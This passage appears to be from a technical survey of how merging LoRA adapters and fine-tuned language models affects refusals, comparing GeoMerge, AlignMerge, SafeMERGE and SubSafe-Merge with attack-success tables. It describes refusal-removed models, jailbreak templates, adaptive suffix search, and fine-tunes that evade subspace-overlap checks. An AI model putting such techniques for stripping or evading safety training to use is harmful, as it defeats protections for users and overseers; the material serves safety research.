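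Stoica and colleagues merged six Llama 3 8B adapters trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They report normalised accuracy, the merged model's accuracy as a percentage of the separate fine-tuned model's. A plain weighted sum averaged 90.2%, TIES alone 90.0%, and TIES with KnOTS 92.9%. In their image experiments, KnOTS still improved TIES by 4 points when the adapters had full rank, so its benefit probably doesn't come from the special symmetry of low-rank factors. *PGSB* (2026) criticises KnOTS for aligning only one side of the updates and for requiring computation that grows with the size of the full weight matrices. Core Space, another alignment method, uses shared directions for both the inputs and the outputs.

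### GeoMerge step by step

GeoMerge, the method that da Silva and colleagues propose, takes a Fréchet mean in the quotient space of LoRA adapters. For each weight matrix, it adds factorising and aligning to the usual iteration for a Fréchet mean:

1. **Factorise.** Write each adapter's update as USVᵀ. The columns of U and V have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and S is a positive definite r by r matrix. The only remaining freedom is a rotation or reflection of the r internal coordinates.
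2. **Align.** Choose a starting estimate of the mean. Rotate or reflect each adapter's internal coordinates to bring it as close as possible to the estimate.
3. **Take logarithms.** Find the arrow from the estimate to each aligned adapter, with separate parts for U, S and V. The S part uses the affine-invariant metric.
4. **Average.** Combine the arrows in proportion to the adapters' shares.
5. **Map back.** Follow the combined arrow to a new estimate and repeat from step 2. Once the estimate settles, multiply out USVᵀ and add it to the base.

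GeoMerge's result does not depend on how the adapters store their factors, but it generally differs from the average of the products. If two rank-one adapters have the same directions and strengths of 1 and 9, the average of the products has strength 5 and GeoMerge gives 3. Neither result depends on how the factors are stored, so that requirement alone doesn't determine the average. GeoMerge also changes the size of the merged update as well as its direction.

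Alignment doesn't prevent interference either. Suppose two rank-one adapters of strength 1 have perpendicular input directions and perpendicular output directions. At rank one, GeoMerge gives half of each update plus two cross terms of the same size, each connecting one adapter's input direction to the other's output direction. Reversing the sign of both cross terms gives an equally good mean, so the mean isn't unique. Some distortion is unavoidable because no rank-one update can contain both originals.

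Da Silva and colleagues therefore also describe a version that raises the rank first. It extends each adapter with directions from the others and gives the new directions a small strength. They tested this version on eight adapters for the image model ViT-B/32, each trained on a different dataset. TSV+Iso-C in the table is a merging rule that reduces overlap between adapters and evens out the strengths of the merged directions.

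| Merging rule | Coordinates | Average normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adding task vectors | Ordinary | 63.78% |
| TIES | Ordinary | 63.70% |
| TIES | KnOTS | 67.73% |
| TSV+Iso-C | Ordinary | 71.55% |
| TSV+Iso-C | KnOTS | 74.02% |
| TSV+Iso-C | Core Space | 76.43% |
| TSV+Iso-C | GeoMerge's extended adapters, aligned | 75.97% |
| GeoMerge | GeoMerge's extended adapters | 77.10% |

GeoMerge beat its best rival by 0.67 points. It led on four of the eight datasets, with its two largest leads on MNIST and SVHN, both of which contain images of digits. On the other six, it trailed by an average of 0.4 points. The comparison on the same extended adapters is a better test of the geometry, and GeoMerge led there by 1.13 points. But the rules still differ in more than their metric, because TSV+Iso-C changes the strengths of the directions. Switching from plain addition to TSV+Iso-C in ordinary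 coordinates gained almost 8 points, far more than GeoMerge's lead. Da Silva and colleagues give no error bars, citing limited computing power.

Their language test used the same six tasks as the KnOTS experiment, with GeoMerge at the adapters' original rank of 16. They report that GeoMerge did better overall than adding task vectors but worse on two tasks. It scored 92.2% against 95.3% on MNLI and 93.7% against 96.7% on SciTail. They expect the version with added rank to do considerably better but lacked the hardware to run it on these adapters.

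GeoMerge is also slow. When Da Silva and colleagues merged the language adapters, adding task vectors took 9 seconds, KnOTS took about 70 minutes, and GeoMerge took about two hours, or one hour with approximate logarithms. They don't know the best way to add rank and haven't found a way to combine GeoMerge with trimming rules. They tested only classification, so it is still unknown whether GeoMerge preserves refusals.

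### Refusals after merging adapters

The algebra suggests how a bad merge could damage a safety adapter. If S is a safety adapter and T a task adapter, averaging their factors in equal shares gives the update

¼ × (B_S A_S + B_T A_T + B_S A_T + B_T A_S)

The safety adapter's own update has a coefficient of ¼, half of what it would have in an average of the products. The term B_T A_S connects the inputs that matter for safety to the outputs of the task adapter, and B_S A_T connects the inputs that matter for the task to the outputs of the safety adapter. The merged model might therefore refuse harmful requests less strongly and refuse harmless ones more often. In an extreme case, averaging the factors of two copies of the same safety adapter, identical except that their factors have opposite signs, would remove its safety training completely. These effects are inferred from the formulas, and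 they might be much smaller in real adapters.

Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing it. They trained four rank-32 adapters for Llama-3-8B, covering language understanding, mathematics, coding and safety, and merged them in equal shares. Their "concatenated" merging averages the products of the adapter factors. Their "linear" merging averages the factors themselves, so it differs from the linear average of the models' full weights. They measured refusals on HEx-PHI.

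| Adapter or merge | Harmful requests refused | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate adapter for each task | 91.6% | 64.4% | 34.7% |
| Products averaged | 84.4% | 57.8% | 13.0% |
| Factors averaged | 79.4% | 54.1% | 14.2% |
| TIES on the factors | 77.8% | 24.0% | 32.5% |
| DARE on the factors | 74.1% | 48.9% | 34.1% |

Averaging the products kept the refusal rate 5 points higher than averaging the factors. It also did better with both versions of LoRI, Zhang and colleagues' own kind of adapter, which keeps A fixed at random values. The difference was 0.7 points when all of B was trained and 5.9 points when only a tenth of it was. All three results favor averaging the products, which agrees with the algebra. However, HEx-PHI contains only about 300 requests, so a 5-point gap is about 15 answers.

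The size of the merged updates could also explain part of the gap. In Zhang and colleagues' formula for averaging the factors, each adapter's share multiplies both A and B, so the adapter's own update is multiplied by the square of its share. With a share of 0.3, the safety update would have a coefficient of 0.09 instead of 0.3. If their code follows the formula, the merges differed greatly in size as well as in their cross terms. It would be fairer to scale the two merged updates to the same norm before comparing them.

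The best merge refused only 86.6% of the harmful requests. For uses that need strong safety, Zhang and colleagues recommend training the safety adapter first and then fine-tuning it on the new task instead of merging.

Other comparisons vary the merging rule but don't isolate the effect of alignment. *SafeMERGE* (2025), which merges selected layers of a fine-tuned model with a safety-trained one, found plain linear merging and DARE about equally safe. TIES improved safety in one experiment and made the model more harmful in some others. In *Jailbreak to Protect* (2026), some standard rules for merging a safety adapter with a user's adapter gave slightly fewer harmful answers than the paper's own rule, but lowered task accuracy by a clearer margin.

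Alignment might also favour some adapters over others. Lu, Li and colleagues found in *On the Representation Geometry of LoRA Model Merging* that methods based on the same factorisation as KnOTS mainly capture what the tasks share, while another factorisation, CUR, better preserves what is specific to one task. The first kind of method could therefore weaken the effect of a single safety adapter merged with several task adapters, especially if one then reduces the merged adapter to the original rank. Testing this would require measuring refusals before and after the reduction.

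Some failures have causes other than averaging. *Enhancing AI Safety Through the Fusion of Low Rank Adapters* (2025) reports that a safety adapter wrongly rejected normal prompts when its training data lacked soft refusals, and that stacking adapters without normalising their shares contributed to cut-off answers.

Rounding can also weaken an adapter. Many models store their weights in bf16, a 16-bit format in which adding less than about 0.004 to a weight of 1 has no effect. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) tested each of 51 fine-tuned models with its adapter kept separate and with it added to bf16 weights. Only three models gave the same answers both ways on at least 99% of the test prompts and had closely matching overall scores. One training method, which made small changes spread over many weights, became noticeably less effective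 when the adapter was added, probably because rounding erased some of those changes. Anyone merging a safety adapter can check for this by adding only that adapter to the base model and measuring the ASR before and after.

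## Merges built to protect safety directions

The averages described so far do not treat refusals specially, unless someone computes a Fisher matrix on harmful prompts. AlignMerge, SafeMERGE and SubSafe-Merge estimate which directions in weight space matter for safety, then use the estimate to decide what goes into the merge. This can work well, but the gains often come from something other than geometry, and SubSafe-Merge failed completely on one model that had lost its refusals.

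### Safety subspaces and the overlap measure

A safety subspace is the set of directions along which changes to the weights most affect refusals. Suppose that a matrix U has k such directions as its columns, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Any update Δ to the weights then splits into two parts:

part inside the subspace = PΔ, where P = UUᵀ

part outside the subspace = Δ − PΔ

The overlap is the share of the update's squared length that lies inside:

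overlap = ‖PΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖²

If the subspace is the first axis of a plane, the update (3, 4) has an overlap of 9/25, or 0.36. Real overlaps are usually much smaller. A random update has an expected overlap of k/d, where k is the number of directions in the subspace and d is the total number of dimensions. For eight directions out of 4,096, that is about 0.002.

The directions can be found from data. For *AlignGuard-LoRA*, a method for safer fine-tuning, Das, Borah and colleagues (2025) compute a Fisher matrix and take the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, which are the directions of greatest sensitivity. They penalize movement along these directions, and the penalty has the same form as the quadratic estimate of lost alignment.

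They compute this Fisher matrix from the task's loss, so its most sensitive directions may not be related to safety. To check, they tested the directions on 10,000 safe and unsafe prompts, and report that even small movements along them made the model refuse unsafe prompts significantly less often.

The other way to find safety directions is to take two versions of a model, one safer than the other, subtract their weights, and keep the strongest directions of the difference. This requires no harmful prompts, but the difference also includes everything else that distinguishes the two versions. For example, a chat model differs from its base model in its ability to follow instructions as well as in its refusals.

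### AlignMerge

Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *AlignMerge*, start from a base model that already follows instructions and merge safety-trained models with task experts around it. They choose the merge that minimises

L_geo + λ_align × L_align + λ_bud × L_bud

- L_geo keeps the merge close to the experts in Fisher–Rao distance, which depends on how much the models' answers differ.
- L_align penalises movement along the directions in an estimated safety subspace.
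- L_bud penalises merges that go over a set budget for lost alignment.

The two λs set the weight of the safety terms. AlignMerge measures alignment with the Alignment Quality Index (AQI), which scores how cleanly aligned and misaligned behaviour separate in the model's internal representations. The method therefore needs examples of both kinds of behaviour as well as the models.

Would it work as well with straight-line distance? A simplified version suggests that it might. Take a single safety direction, with the base at 0 and the average of the experts at m. Let f be the Fisher sensitivity in that direction, the same for every expert, and let λ be the strength of the alignment penalty. Minimising

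½ × f × (x − m)² + ½ × λ × x²

gives x = m × f / (f + λ). Without the penalty, x is m, the linear average, as under any fixed metric. With λ = 3, straight-line distance (f = 1) moves the merge three quarters of the way back to the base, while a Fisher sensitivity of 9 moves it back only a quarter of the way. Raising λ to 27 makes the Fisher version match the straight-line one. In this direction, then, changing the metric has the same effect as changing the strength of the penalty.

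AlignMerge works in a local Fisher chart around the base, which suggests that it uses a single metric for all the experts. If it used a separate Fisher matrix for each expert, the geometry term would act more like Fisher merging and could have an effect of its own.

Roy and colleagues report better scores for alignment as judged by a language model, AQI and toxicity across five model families. The merges also matched or beat the best expert on instruction following, reasoning and helpfulness. They moved less within the safety subspace and broke the alignment budget less often than Fisher merging, TIES, SafeMERGE and MergeAlign, as expected from a method that penalises both directly. The toxicity and judge scores are more independent evidence that the merges are safer.

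Beating Fisher merging doesn't show that the geometry helps. Fisher merging also uses Fisher information but has no safety terms, so the result, if anything, suggests that the safety terms help. A cleaner test would keep both safety terms, replace Fisher–Rao distance with straight-line distance, and retune the λs for each version.

### SafeMERGE

SafeMERGE repairs a chat model whose LoRA fine-tuning has weakened its refusals. It needs the chat model, its base model, and a second LoRA adapter trained on safe answers to harmful prompts. *SafeMERGE* trained candidates for this safe adapter on 100 to 2,500 examples and kept the safest one for each model. The same safe adapter can repair fine-tunes for many tasks.

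For each layer with an adapter update, the procedure is:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the chat model's weights to get V.
2. Compute C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖. Multiplying an update by C emphasises the directions in which the chat model differs most from its base.
3. Compute ρ, the cosine of the angle between the fine-tuned update ΔW and CΔW.
4. If ρ is below a threshold τ, replace the update with α × (fine-tuned update) + (1 − α) × (safe update). Otherwise leave it alone.

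The best thresholds were between about 0.6 and 0.8, and the best merges usually took 60% to 90% of each blended layer from the fine-tuned model. The method blended 28 of 64 updates in Llama-2, 29 of 64 in Llama-3.1, and 34 of 56 in the Qwen models.

The experiments used four chat models fine-tuned on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and, separately, on PubMedQA (biomedical questions). The table gives the ASR on DirectHarm, a list of harmful requests. SafeLoRA, an earlier method, uses the same V and the same kind of threshold, but it has no safe adapter and instead projects the failing updates onto the subspace.

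| Model and task | Task score, fine-tuned | Task score, SafeMERGE | ASR, original chat model | ASR, fine-tuned | ASR, SafeLoRA | ASR, SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 27.4% | 27.0% | 5.0% | 27.8% | 10.2% | 7.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, PubMedQA | 72.6% | 72.2% | 5.0% | 12.5% | 10.7% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 78.2% | 78.5% | 11.3% | 28.3% | 15.1% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PubMedQA | 78.8% | 79.0% | 11.3% | 23.5% | 16.7% | 9.1% |
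| Qwen-2-7B, GSM8K | 70.1% | 72.9% | 18.2% | 25.3% | 22.3% | 8.2% |
| Qwen-2-7B, PubMedQA | 79.6% | 80.3% | 18.2% | 26.0% | 19.5% | 8.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.4% | 14.2% | 22.1% | 19.4% | 10.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, PubMedQA | 78.8% | 79.5% | 14.2% | 20.2% | 17.1% | 11.1% |

The average ASR fell from 23.2% to 8.9%, and no task score dropped by more than half a point. On HEx-PHI, the ASR also fell in all eight experiments. But the tests used only direct harmful requests, so they don't show how well the merges would resist jailbreaks.

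Much of the improvement probably comes from the safe adapter. SafeLoRA, which uses the same subspace, lowered the average ASR only to 16.4%, about half of SafeMERGE's reduction. In six of the eight experiments, the SafeMERGE model was safer than the original chat model, so the adapter added to the original safety training. Mixing 2,500 safety examples into the fine-tuning data, without merging, lowered the average ASR to 12.0%.

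The test for choosing layers also gives an update and its reverse the same score, ρ. C has no negative eigenvalues, so ρ is never negative. An update that weakens refusals therefore scores the same as one that strengthens them by the same amount. If V had a single strong direction, an update that exactly undid the safety training would score 1, the maximum, and SafeMERGE would leave it unchanged. The formula catches only updates that are unrelated to the safety direction, although *SafeMERGE* describes the test as also catching opposed ones.

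One experiment compared Euclidean distance with cosine as measures of deviation for choosing which layers to merge. With Euclidean distance, the attack success rate was 17.4% on Llama-3.1 and 15.8% on Qwen-2. GSM8K scores were 42.1% and 45.3%, far below the original chat models' 73.8% and 58.4%. Blending some layers with a safe adapter shouldn't do that much damage, so I would suspect the settings of the Euclidean version before concluding much about distance. Both versions combined the chosen layers linearly, so the experiment varied which layers were merged but not the kind of average.

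### SubSafe-Merge

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, estimate the subspace from a different pair of models. They subtract the weights of a refusal-removed model, a public copy of a safety-trained model that someone has altered so that it rarely refuses, from the weights of the original. In each layer, they keep the k strongest output directions of the difference. SubSafe-Merge then removes the part of each task vector τᵢ that lies in this subspace:

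merged model = base + Σ λᵢ × (τᵢ − Pτᵢ)

It needs no safety data and no safe adapter, only a refusal-removed copy of the same base.

This pair isolates refusals much better than a chat model and its raw base do. When Ma and colleagues removed only the strongest direction from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its ASR rose from 20% to 64%, while its GSM8K score fell from 80% to 79% and MMLU from 74% to 73%. Removing that direction clearly weakens refusals in this model but hardly affects mathematics or general knowledge.

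SubSafe-Merge and SafeMERGE treat the same update very differently. The table shows a made-up example in which the subspace is the first axis and positive values on that axis strengthen refusals.

| Update | Overlap | ρ | SafeMERGE with τ = 0.7 | SubSafe-Merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3), strengthens refusals | 0.64 | 0.80 | Leaves it alone | Cuts it to (0, 3) |
| (−4, 3), weakens refusals | 0.64 | 0.80 | Leaves it alone | Cuts it to (0, 3) |
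| (0.5, 5), mostly unrelated | 0.01 | 0.10 | Blends in a safe update | Cuts it to (0, 5) |

SafeMERGE intervenes when an update lies mostly outside the subspace, while SubSafe-Merge removes the part of an update that lies inside it. SubSafe-Merge is better at stopping an update that directly reverses safety training. But it would also remove the useful part of a safety expert's task vector, so it makes little sense to apply it to a model merged in to improve refusals.

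To test the method, Ma and colleagues merged refusal-removed models into three safety-trained ones with a merge coefficient of 0.6 and k = 8. They measured the attack success rate on 400 harmful requests, counting an answer as harmful only if two judges agreed that it was.

| Model | ASR, original | ASR, plain merge | ASR, SubSafe-Merge | GSM8K, plain merge | GSM8K, SubSafe-Merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
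| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.5% | 46.0% | 18.2% | 80% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.0% | 30.7% | 18.0% | 69% | 71% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.3% | 59.0% | 48.0% | 49% | 49% |

The ASR returned to about its original level in all three models, with no loss in mathematics. This result was almost guaranteed, because the refusal-removed task vectors had an overlap of about 0.99 with the subspace, partly because the subspace came from a model altered in the same way. Removing 99% of a vector's squared length leaves about a tenth of its length. The SubSafe-Merge models were therefore almost the same as the originals, which explains their matching refusal rates and mathematics scores.

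For the same reason, the comparison with simply shrinking the task vector is weaker evidence for SubSafe-Merge than it appears. A plain Qwen merge with a coefficient of 0.2 still had an ASR of about 26%, against 18% for SubSafe-Merge. But projection shortened the task vector to about the length that a plain merge with a coefficient of 0.05 would have added. A more informative test would use a model that had gained a useful skill and lost its refusals, and check whether SubSafe-Merge kept the skill.

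Ma and colleagues also compared their method with a version of SafeMERGE, which had an ASR of 16.5% on the same Qwen merge, and found the two about equally safe. Their version of SafeMERGE dropped a layer's whole update when too much of it lay inside the subspace, whereas the published method blends in a safe adapter when too little of it does. This comparison is therefore weak evidence of how the published method would perform.

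Neither repair made Qwen much harder to jailbreak. In a test that tried several public jailbreak prompts for each of 50 requests, the original model had an attack success rate of 76%, SubSafe-Merge 76% and the SafeMERGE version 74%.

### A model that SubSafe-Merge missed

The method does much worse when the unsafe model was made unsafe in a different way. Ma and colleagues repeated the Qwen experiment with a public model whose refusals had been weakened by ordinary fine-tuning. On its own, this model had an attack success rate (ASR) of 63%, about as high as that of the refusal-removed model in the first test, but its overlap with the safety subspace was 0.001.

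| Model merged into Qwen | Overlap | ASR, plain merge | ASR, SubSafe-Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals removed in the same way as for the subspace | 0.99 | 46% | 18% |
| Refusals removed in a different way | 0.32 | 62% | 42% |
| Fine-tuned on general instructions (Alpaca) | 0.034 | 28% | 29% |
| Refusals weakened by ordinary fine-tuning | 0.001 | 47% | 45% |

The repair was complete at an overlap of 0.99, about half complete at 0.32, and nearly absent at 0.001. The drop from 47% to 45% is about eight answers out of 400. The Alpaca model is a milder failure of the same kind, since its training data were harmless and raised the attack success rate by only 8 points.

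The overlap also fails as a warning sign, because mathematics, coding, medical, financial and legal adapters all had overlaps of about 0.001, the same as the dangerous fine-tune. A random update would have roughly the same overlap, since k/d for eight directions is about 0.002 in a layer with 4,096 outputs and lower in wider layers. An overlap of 0.001 therefore means only that the update has no special relationship to this subspace, not that the model has avoided changes to anything important.

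A survey of six public versions of Qwen with weakened refusals had similar results. Five had ASRs between 42% and 68%, but their overlaps were 0.99, 0.32, 0.29, 0.002 and 0.001. The sixth had an overlap of 0.003 and an ASR of 21%, barely above the original model's. No overlap threshold would separate it from the five more dangerous models. Two versions from the same developer had overlaps of 0.003 and 0.32.

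Ma and colleagues acknowledge that testing a model directly is more sensitive than measuring its overlap, which has the advantage of needing no data. Anyone who could run the model would have caught the dangerous fine-tune immediately by testing it with a list of harmful requests.

### Does safety occupy a few known directions?

The missed model is a serious problem for at least the strong form of this assumption. The measurements make it unlikely that a small movement inside the subspace caused the damage. The dangerous task vector was only 12% as long as the difference that defined the subspace, and only about 3% of the vector's length lay inside it. The medical adapter moved several times as far into the subspace. When SubSafe-Merge completely removed the part of the task vector inside the subspace, the ASR hardly changed, so the damage must have come from outside it.

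Yet removing a single direction tripled Qwen's ASR. These two results are compatible if refusals depend on that direction and on other parts of the network, so that damaging any of them could stop the model refusing. A subspace estimated from one kind of damage would then protect only against that kind. Adding more directions from the same pair of models wouldn't help much, because the first already accounts for nearly all of the difference between them. One could combine subspaces from several differently altered models, but the survey suggests that each new way of weakening refusals might need its own subspace.

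In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption more broadly on five Llama and Qwen models. They took the strongest directions in the difference between each base model and its chat version, as SafeMERGE does. They did the same for the difference between the base model and a version trained only on safe answers. They then fine-tuned the safer models on either mathematics or harmful answers and measured how much of each update lay in these directions.

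The harmful updates overlapped with the directions about as much as the mathematics updates did, though they should have overlapped more if the directions were specific to safety. Both overlapped about as much with random subspaces of equal size. The directions did have unusually strong effects, but not only on safety. Keeping only the part of an update that lay along them preserved more mathematical ability and more harmfulness than keeping a random part of the same size.

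They also tried a repair much like SubSafe-Merge. They fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, then removed the update's components along the strongest directions. Harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together. Removing the supposed safety directions reduced mathematical ability more than removing random directions did, and reduced harmfulness no faster. The fine-tuning had caused fairly mild damage, which makes a selective effect harder to detect. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it raised the average harmfulness score only from 1.30 to 1.96 on a scale from 1 to 5.

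A third test compared the updates with one another. The harmful updates overlapped most with the mathematics updates. For the models trained only on safe answers, the closest match was between safety training and mathematics. If safety had its own region of weight space, safety training and harmful training should share directions, since they change the same behaviour in opposite ways. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the strongest directions reflect learning in general.

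Their subspaces are cruder than the one behind SubSafe-Merge, and they don't rule out a direction as specific as the one found in Qwen. The results are more troubling for SafeMERGE, which uses the difference between a chat model and its base to decide which layers need repair. If that difference mostly reflects general learning, the cosine test may not be finding unsafe layers, and the safe adapter could be responsible for nearly all of the safety gain. A simple check would be to blend the same number of randomly chosen layers. If the ASR fell just as far and the task scores stayed as high, the safety geometry would be unnecessary.

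*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* raises a different objection to fixed subspaces. It accepts that safety is concentrated in a few sensitive directions, and cites earlier work in which removing the 3% of a model's weights most important to safety destroyed its refusals. Its objection is that the weights drift into those directions during training, as described in the first section. The distance they move along those directions grows with the square of training time, and the damage grows with the square of that distance, so the damage grows with the fourth power of training time.

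This objection applies more to safeguards that check the direction of fine-tuning at the start than to merging. A task vector already includes any drift into the subspace during fine-tuning, so projecting the vector off the subspace removes that drift too. The theory also doesn't fully explain the missed model, whose refusals collapsed even though it hardly moved into the estimated subspace. Perhaps the refusal-removed model gave a poor estimate of the sensitive directions, and a Fisher matrix computed on harmful prompts would have found them. Measuring the same task vector against both subspaces would help show whether SubSafe-Merge needs a better estimate or whether a small subspace can't capture safety.

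## Influences other than geometry: the models, their proportions and the size of their changes

Swapping one of the models in a merge, or changing its merge coefficient, can move the attack success rate by tens of percentage points, even with the same rule for combining the weights. Changing the rule usually moves it much less. Geometry therefore accounts for little of the variation in most published comparisons, although few of them included a curved average.

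### One unsafe model in the merge

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, merged chat models with less safe expert models. They paired Mistral-7B-Instruct with MAmmoTH-2-7B, a science and mathematics model, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with OpenBioLLM-8B, a biomedical model. The chat models scored 91.5 and 97.9 for safe answers to fixed prompts, and the experts scored 64.8 and 48.3.

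Hammoud and colleagues compared TIES, DARE-TIES, SLERP and LM-Cocktail. LM-Cocktail is a linear average that gives larger shares to models with a lower loss on sample questions. For every rule except LM-Cocktail, they first ran a grid search for the coefficients with the best expert accuracy. They then tried an evolutionary search, which samples many sets of coefficients and keeps sampling near the best ones. The table leaves out DARE-TIES, which always scored within 1 point of TIES.

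| Merging rule | How they chose the coefficients | Safety, Mistral pair | Safety, Llama pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIES | Grid search | 72.7 | 89.3 |
| TIES | Evolutionary search, expert questions | 61.6 | 79.8 |
| TIES | Evolutionary search, expert and harmful questions | 78.1 | 96.0 |
| SLERP | Grid search | 75.1 | 82.3 |
| SLERP | Evolutionary search, expert questions | 71.9 | 86.0 |
| SLERP | Evolutionary search, expert and harmful questions | 77.6 | 90.7 |
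| LM-Cocktail | Loss on expert questions | 72.5 | 92.6 |
| LM-Cocktail | Loss on expert and harmful questions | 74.4 | 94.1 |

Every merge was less safe than its chat model. The paper's subtitle, "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", slightly overstates the result for the Llama pair, whose merges all scored closer to the chat model than to the expert.

With TIES, the method of choosing the coefficients changed the safety score by about 16 points in both pairs, but expert accuracy by at most 2. SLERP has no consistent advantage or disadvantage here. On the Llama pair, it beat TIES by 6 points when the search used only expert questions, but trailed by 5 to 7 points with the other two methods of choosing coefficients. If the spherical path itself protected refusals, SLERP's lead should not depend on which of these methods was used.

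As a remedy, Hammoud and colleagues proposed adding harmful questions to the search. An uncensored model writes the questions, and all the models in the merge answer them. A safety classifier picks out the refusals, and the search keeps one refusal per question as the target answer. The expert models write and answer questions in their own fields. The search then looks for coefficients that give a low loss on both sets of answers.

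This worked fairly well, and expert accuracy stayed within about half a point of the grid search's, but the merged Mistral pair was still 13 points less safe than its chat model. The remedy uses existing averaging geometry, and with LM-Cocktail it changes only each model's share in a linear average.

### A grid of 120 merges

Ma and colleagues varied the models, the coefficient and the merging rule separately in SkillSafe-Bench, the benchmark on which they also tested SubSafe-Merge. They started from three chat models and added one task vector to each, taken either from a mathematics adapter or from a refusal-removed model. They used four merging rules (adding task vectors, linear averaging, TIES and DARE-TIES) and five coefficients from 0.2 to 1.0. They tested all 120 combinations on 400 harmful requests each.

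The table gives the largest difference that each choice made while the other three stayed fixed. The last three rows use merges made by adding task vectors.

| What changes | What stays fixed | Lowest ASR | Highest ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging rule | Llama, refusal-removed, λ = 0.2 | 17.7% | 21.2% |
| Coefficient, 0.2 to 1.0 | Llama, refusal-removed | 18.2% | 53.0% |
| Task vector, mathematics or refusal-removed | Qwen, λ = 1.0 | 10.7% | 60.3% |
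| Chat model, Llama or Mistral | Mathematics, λ = 0.8 | 6.0% | 65.5% |

Changing the merging rule never moved the ASR by more than 3.5 points, and much of that difference may be noise. With a single task vector, a linear average that gives the fine-tuned model a weight of λ produces the same model as adding λ times the task vector to the base, yet the ASRs for the two methods differed by up to 2.6 points.

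The grid is also an easy test for the rules. With only one task vector, TIES has no conflicts to resolve and only trims. More importantly, all four rules use straight-line geometry. Their agreement suggests that trimming and random dropping matter little in these merges, but it is not evidence about SLERP, Fisher merging or any other average with a different metric.

Part of the gap between Llama and Mistral existed before merging, when their ASRs were 17.0% and 48.3%. Adding the mathematics task vector then lowered Llama's ASR and raised Mistral's. Ma and colleagues suggest that weak safety training fails under almost any merge, while strong safety training survives a harmless one. This is plausible, but Mistral was the only model in the grid with weak safety training.

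According to Ma and colleagues, the apparent improvement in Llama and Qwen is mostly a scoring artefact. Some of the 400 requests ask for copyrighted text. The official check for these requests looks for word-for-word copying, but the researchers had instead used two general safety classifiers, which counted 21% of the answers as harmful across the original models and the mathematics merges. The official check, when rerun, flagged none of them. Of the 50 requests in a subset they studied more closely, 13 were for copyrighted text, so the artefact added about 5 points to ASR there, more than the whole effect of the merging rule.

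The classifiers also make ordinary mistakes. Their joint classification matched human labels on 84 of 100 answers. Errors that affect every merge equally would cancel in a comparison, but I would not read much into a difference of 2 or 3 points between rules.

### Plain requests and jailbreaks

Ma and colleagues tested the 120 merges with plain harmful requests. They also ran an adaptive test on some of the merges, using the subset of 50 requests. In this test, an automatic search keeps adjusting extra text in the prompt to make the model comply.

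With a coefficient of 0.6, the mathematics merges of Qwen and Llama looked about equally safe on plain requests, with ASRs of 10% and 6% on this subset. The search raised Qwen's ASR to 28% and Llama's to 12%. With five times as many search steps, Qwen's ASR rose to 40% while Llama's stayed at 12%. Mistral, which was already unsafe on plain requests, got no worse on average.

The jailbreak test from the previous section covered more model families. For each request, it runs six public templates and keeps the answer that looks least like a refusal. The merges in the table again use the mathematics task vector with a coefficient of 0.6.

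| Model | Plain requests, original | Plain requests, merge | Templates, original | Templates, merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 10% | 76% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8% | 14% | 54% | 70% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 2% | 64% | 60% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12% | 14% | 16% | 14% |

Gemma was the safest model on plain requests, but the jailbreak templates succeeded against its merged version 60% of the time. The original Gemma was about as easy to jailbreak, so merging did not cause this. Only Qwen2.5-14B got noticeably worse after the merge, and its rise of 16 points represents only eight requests out of 50. Most of the weakness therefore came from the original chat models, and anyone testing only the merged models could easily have blamed the merging.

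This second test is not strictly adaptive, because its templates are fixed prompts. One template alone broke the Qwen2.5-7B merge on 74% of requests, slightly more than the 70% for all six together, because the procedure for picking the answer that refused least was imperfect. A longer list of fixed prompts that included some disguised requests would have exposed the problem without any search.

An adaptive test can miss weaknesses too. The automatic search broke the Gemma merge on 4% of requests and the Phi-4-mini merge on 32%, whereas the templates broke the Gemma merge more often than the Phi-4-mini merge. A high ASR under any attack shows that a model is vulnerable, but a low one may only mean that the attack was poorly suited to the model.

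The results of the automatic search come only from merges made by adding task vectors, so the grid shows that the merging rules agree within 3.5 points only on plain requests. The rules could still differ under attack.

### Proportions between a chat model and its base

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* reports that chat training makes models overconfident, which is a good reason to merge a chat model back towards its base. A merge can reduce the overconfidence and even improve accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, an equal merge of Gemma-3-12B and its chat version scored 44.1%, against 42.4% for the base and 39.8% for the chat model.

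But the merges lost safety quickly. In the table, a higher ToxiGen score indicates a safer model. WMDP measures knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm, so a lower score indicates a safer model.

| Chat model's share | Gemma, ToxiGen | Gemma, WMDP | Qwen, ToxiGen | Qwen, WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |
| 90% | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 70% | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
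| 50% | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 30% | 43.2 | 57.8 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| 10% | 43.2 | 57.2 | 59.3 | 60.8 |
| 0% (base) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |

Gemma's ToxiGen score fell 28 points when the base model was given a 10% share of the merge. If scores changed in proportion to the weights, the drop would have been about 4 points. Gemma's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell only from 77.1% to 76.2% over the same step, so someone who checked only whether the merge still behaved like a chat model would have missed the ToxiGen loss.

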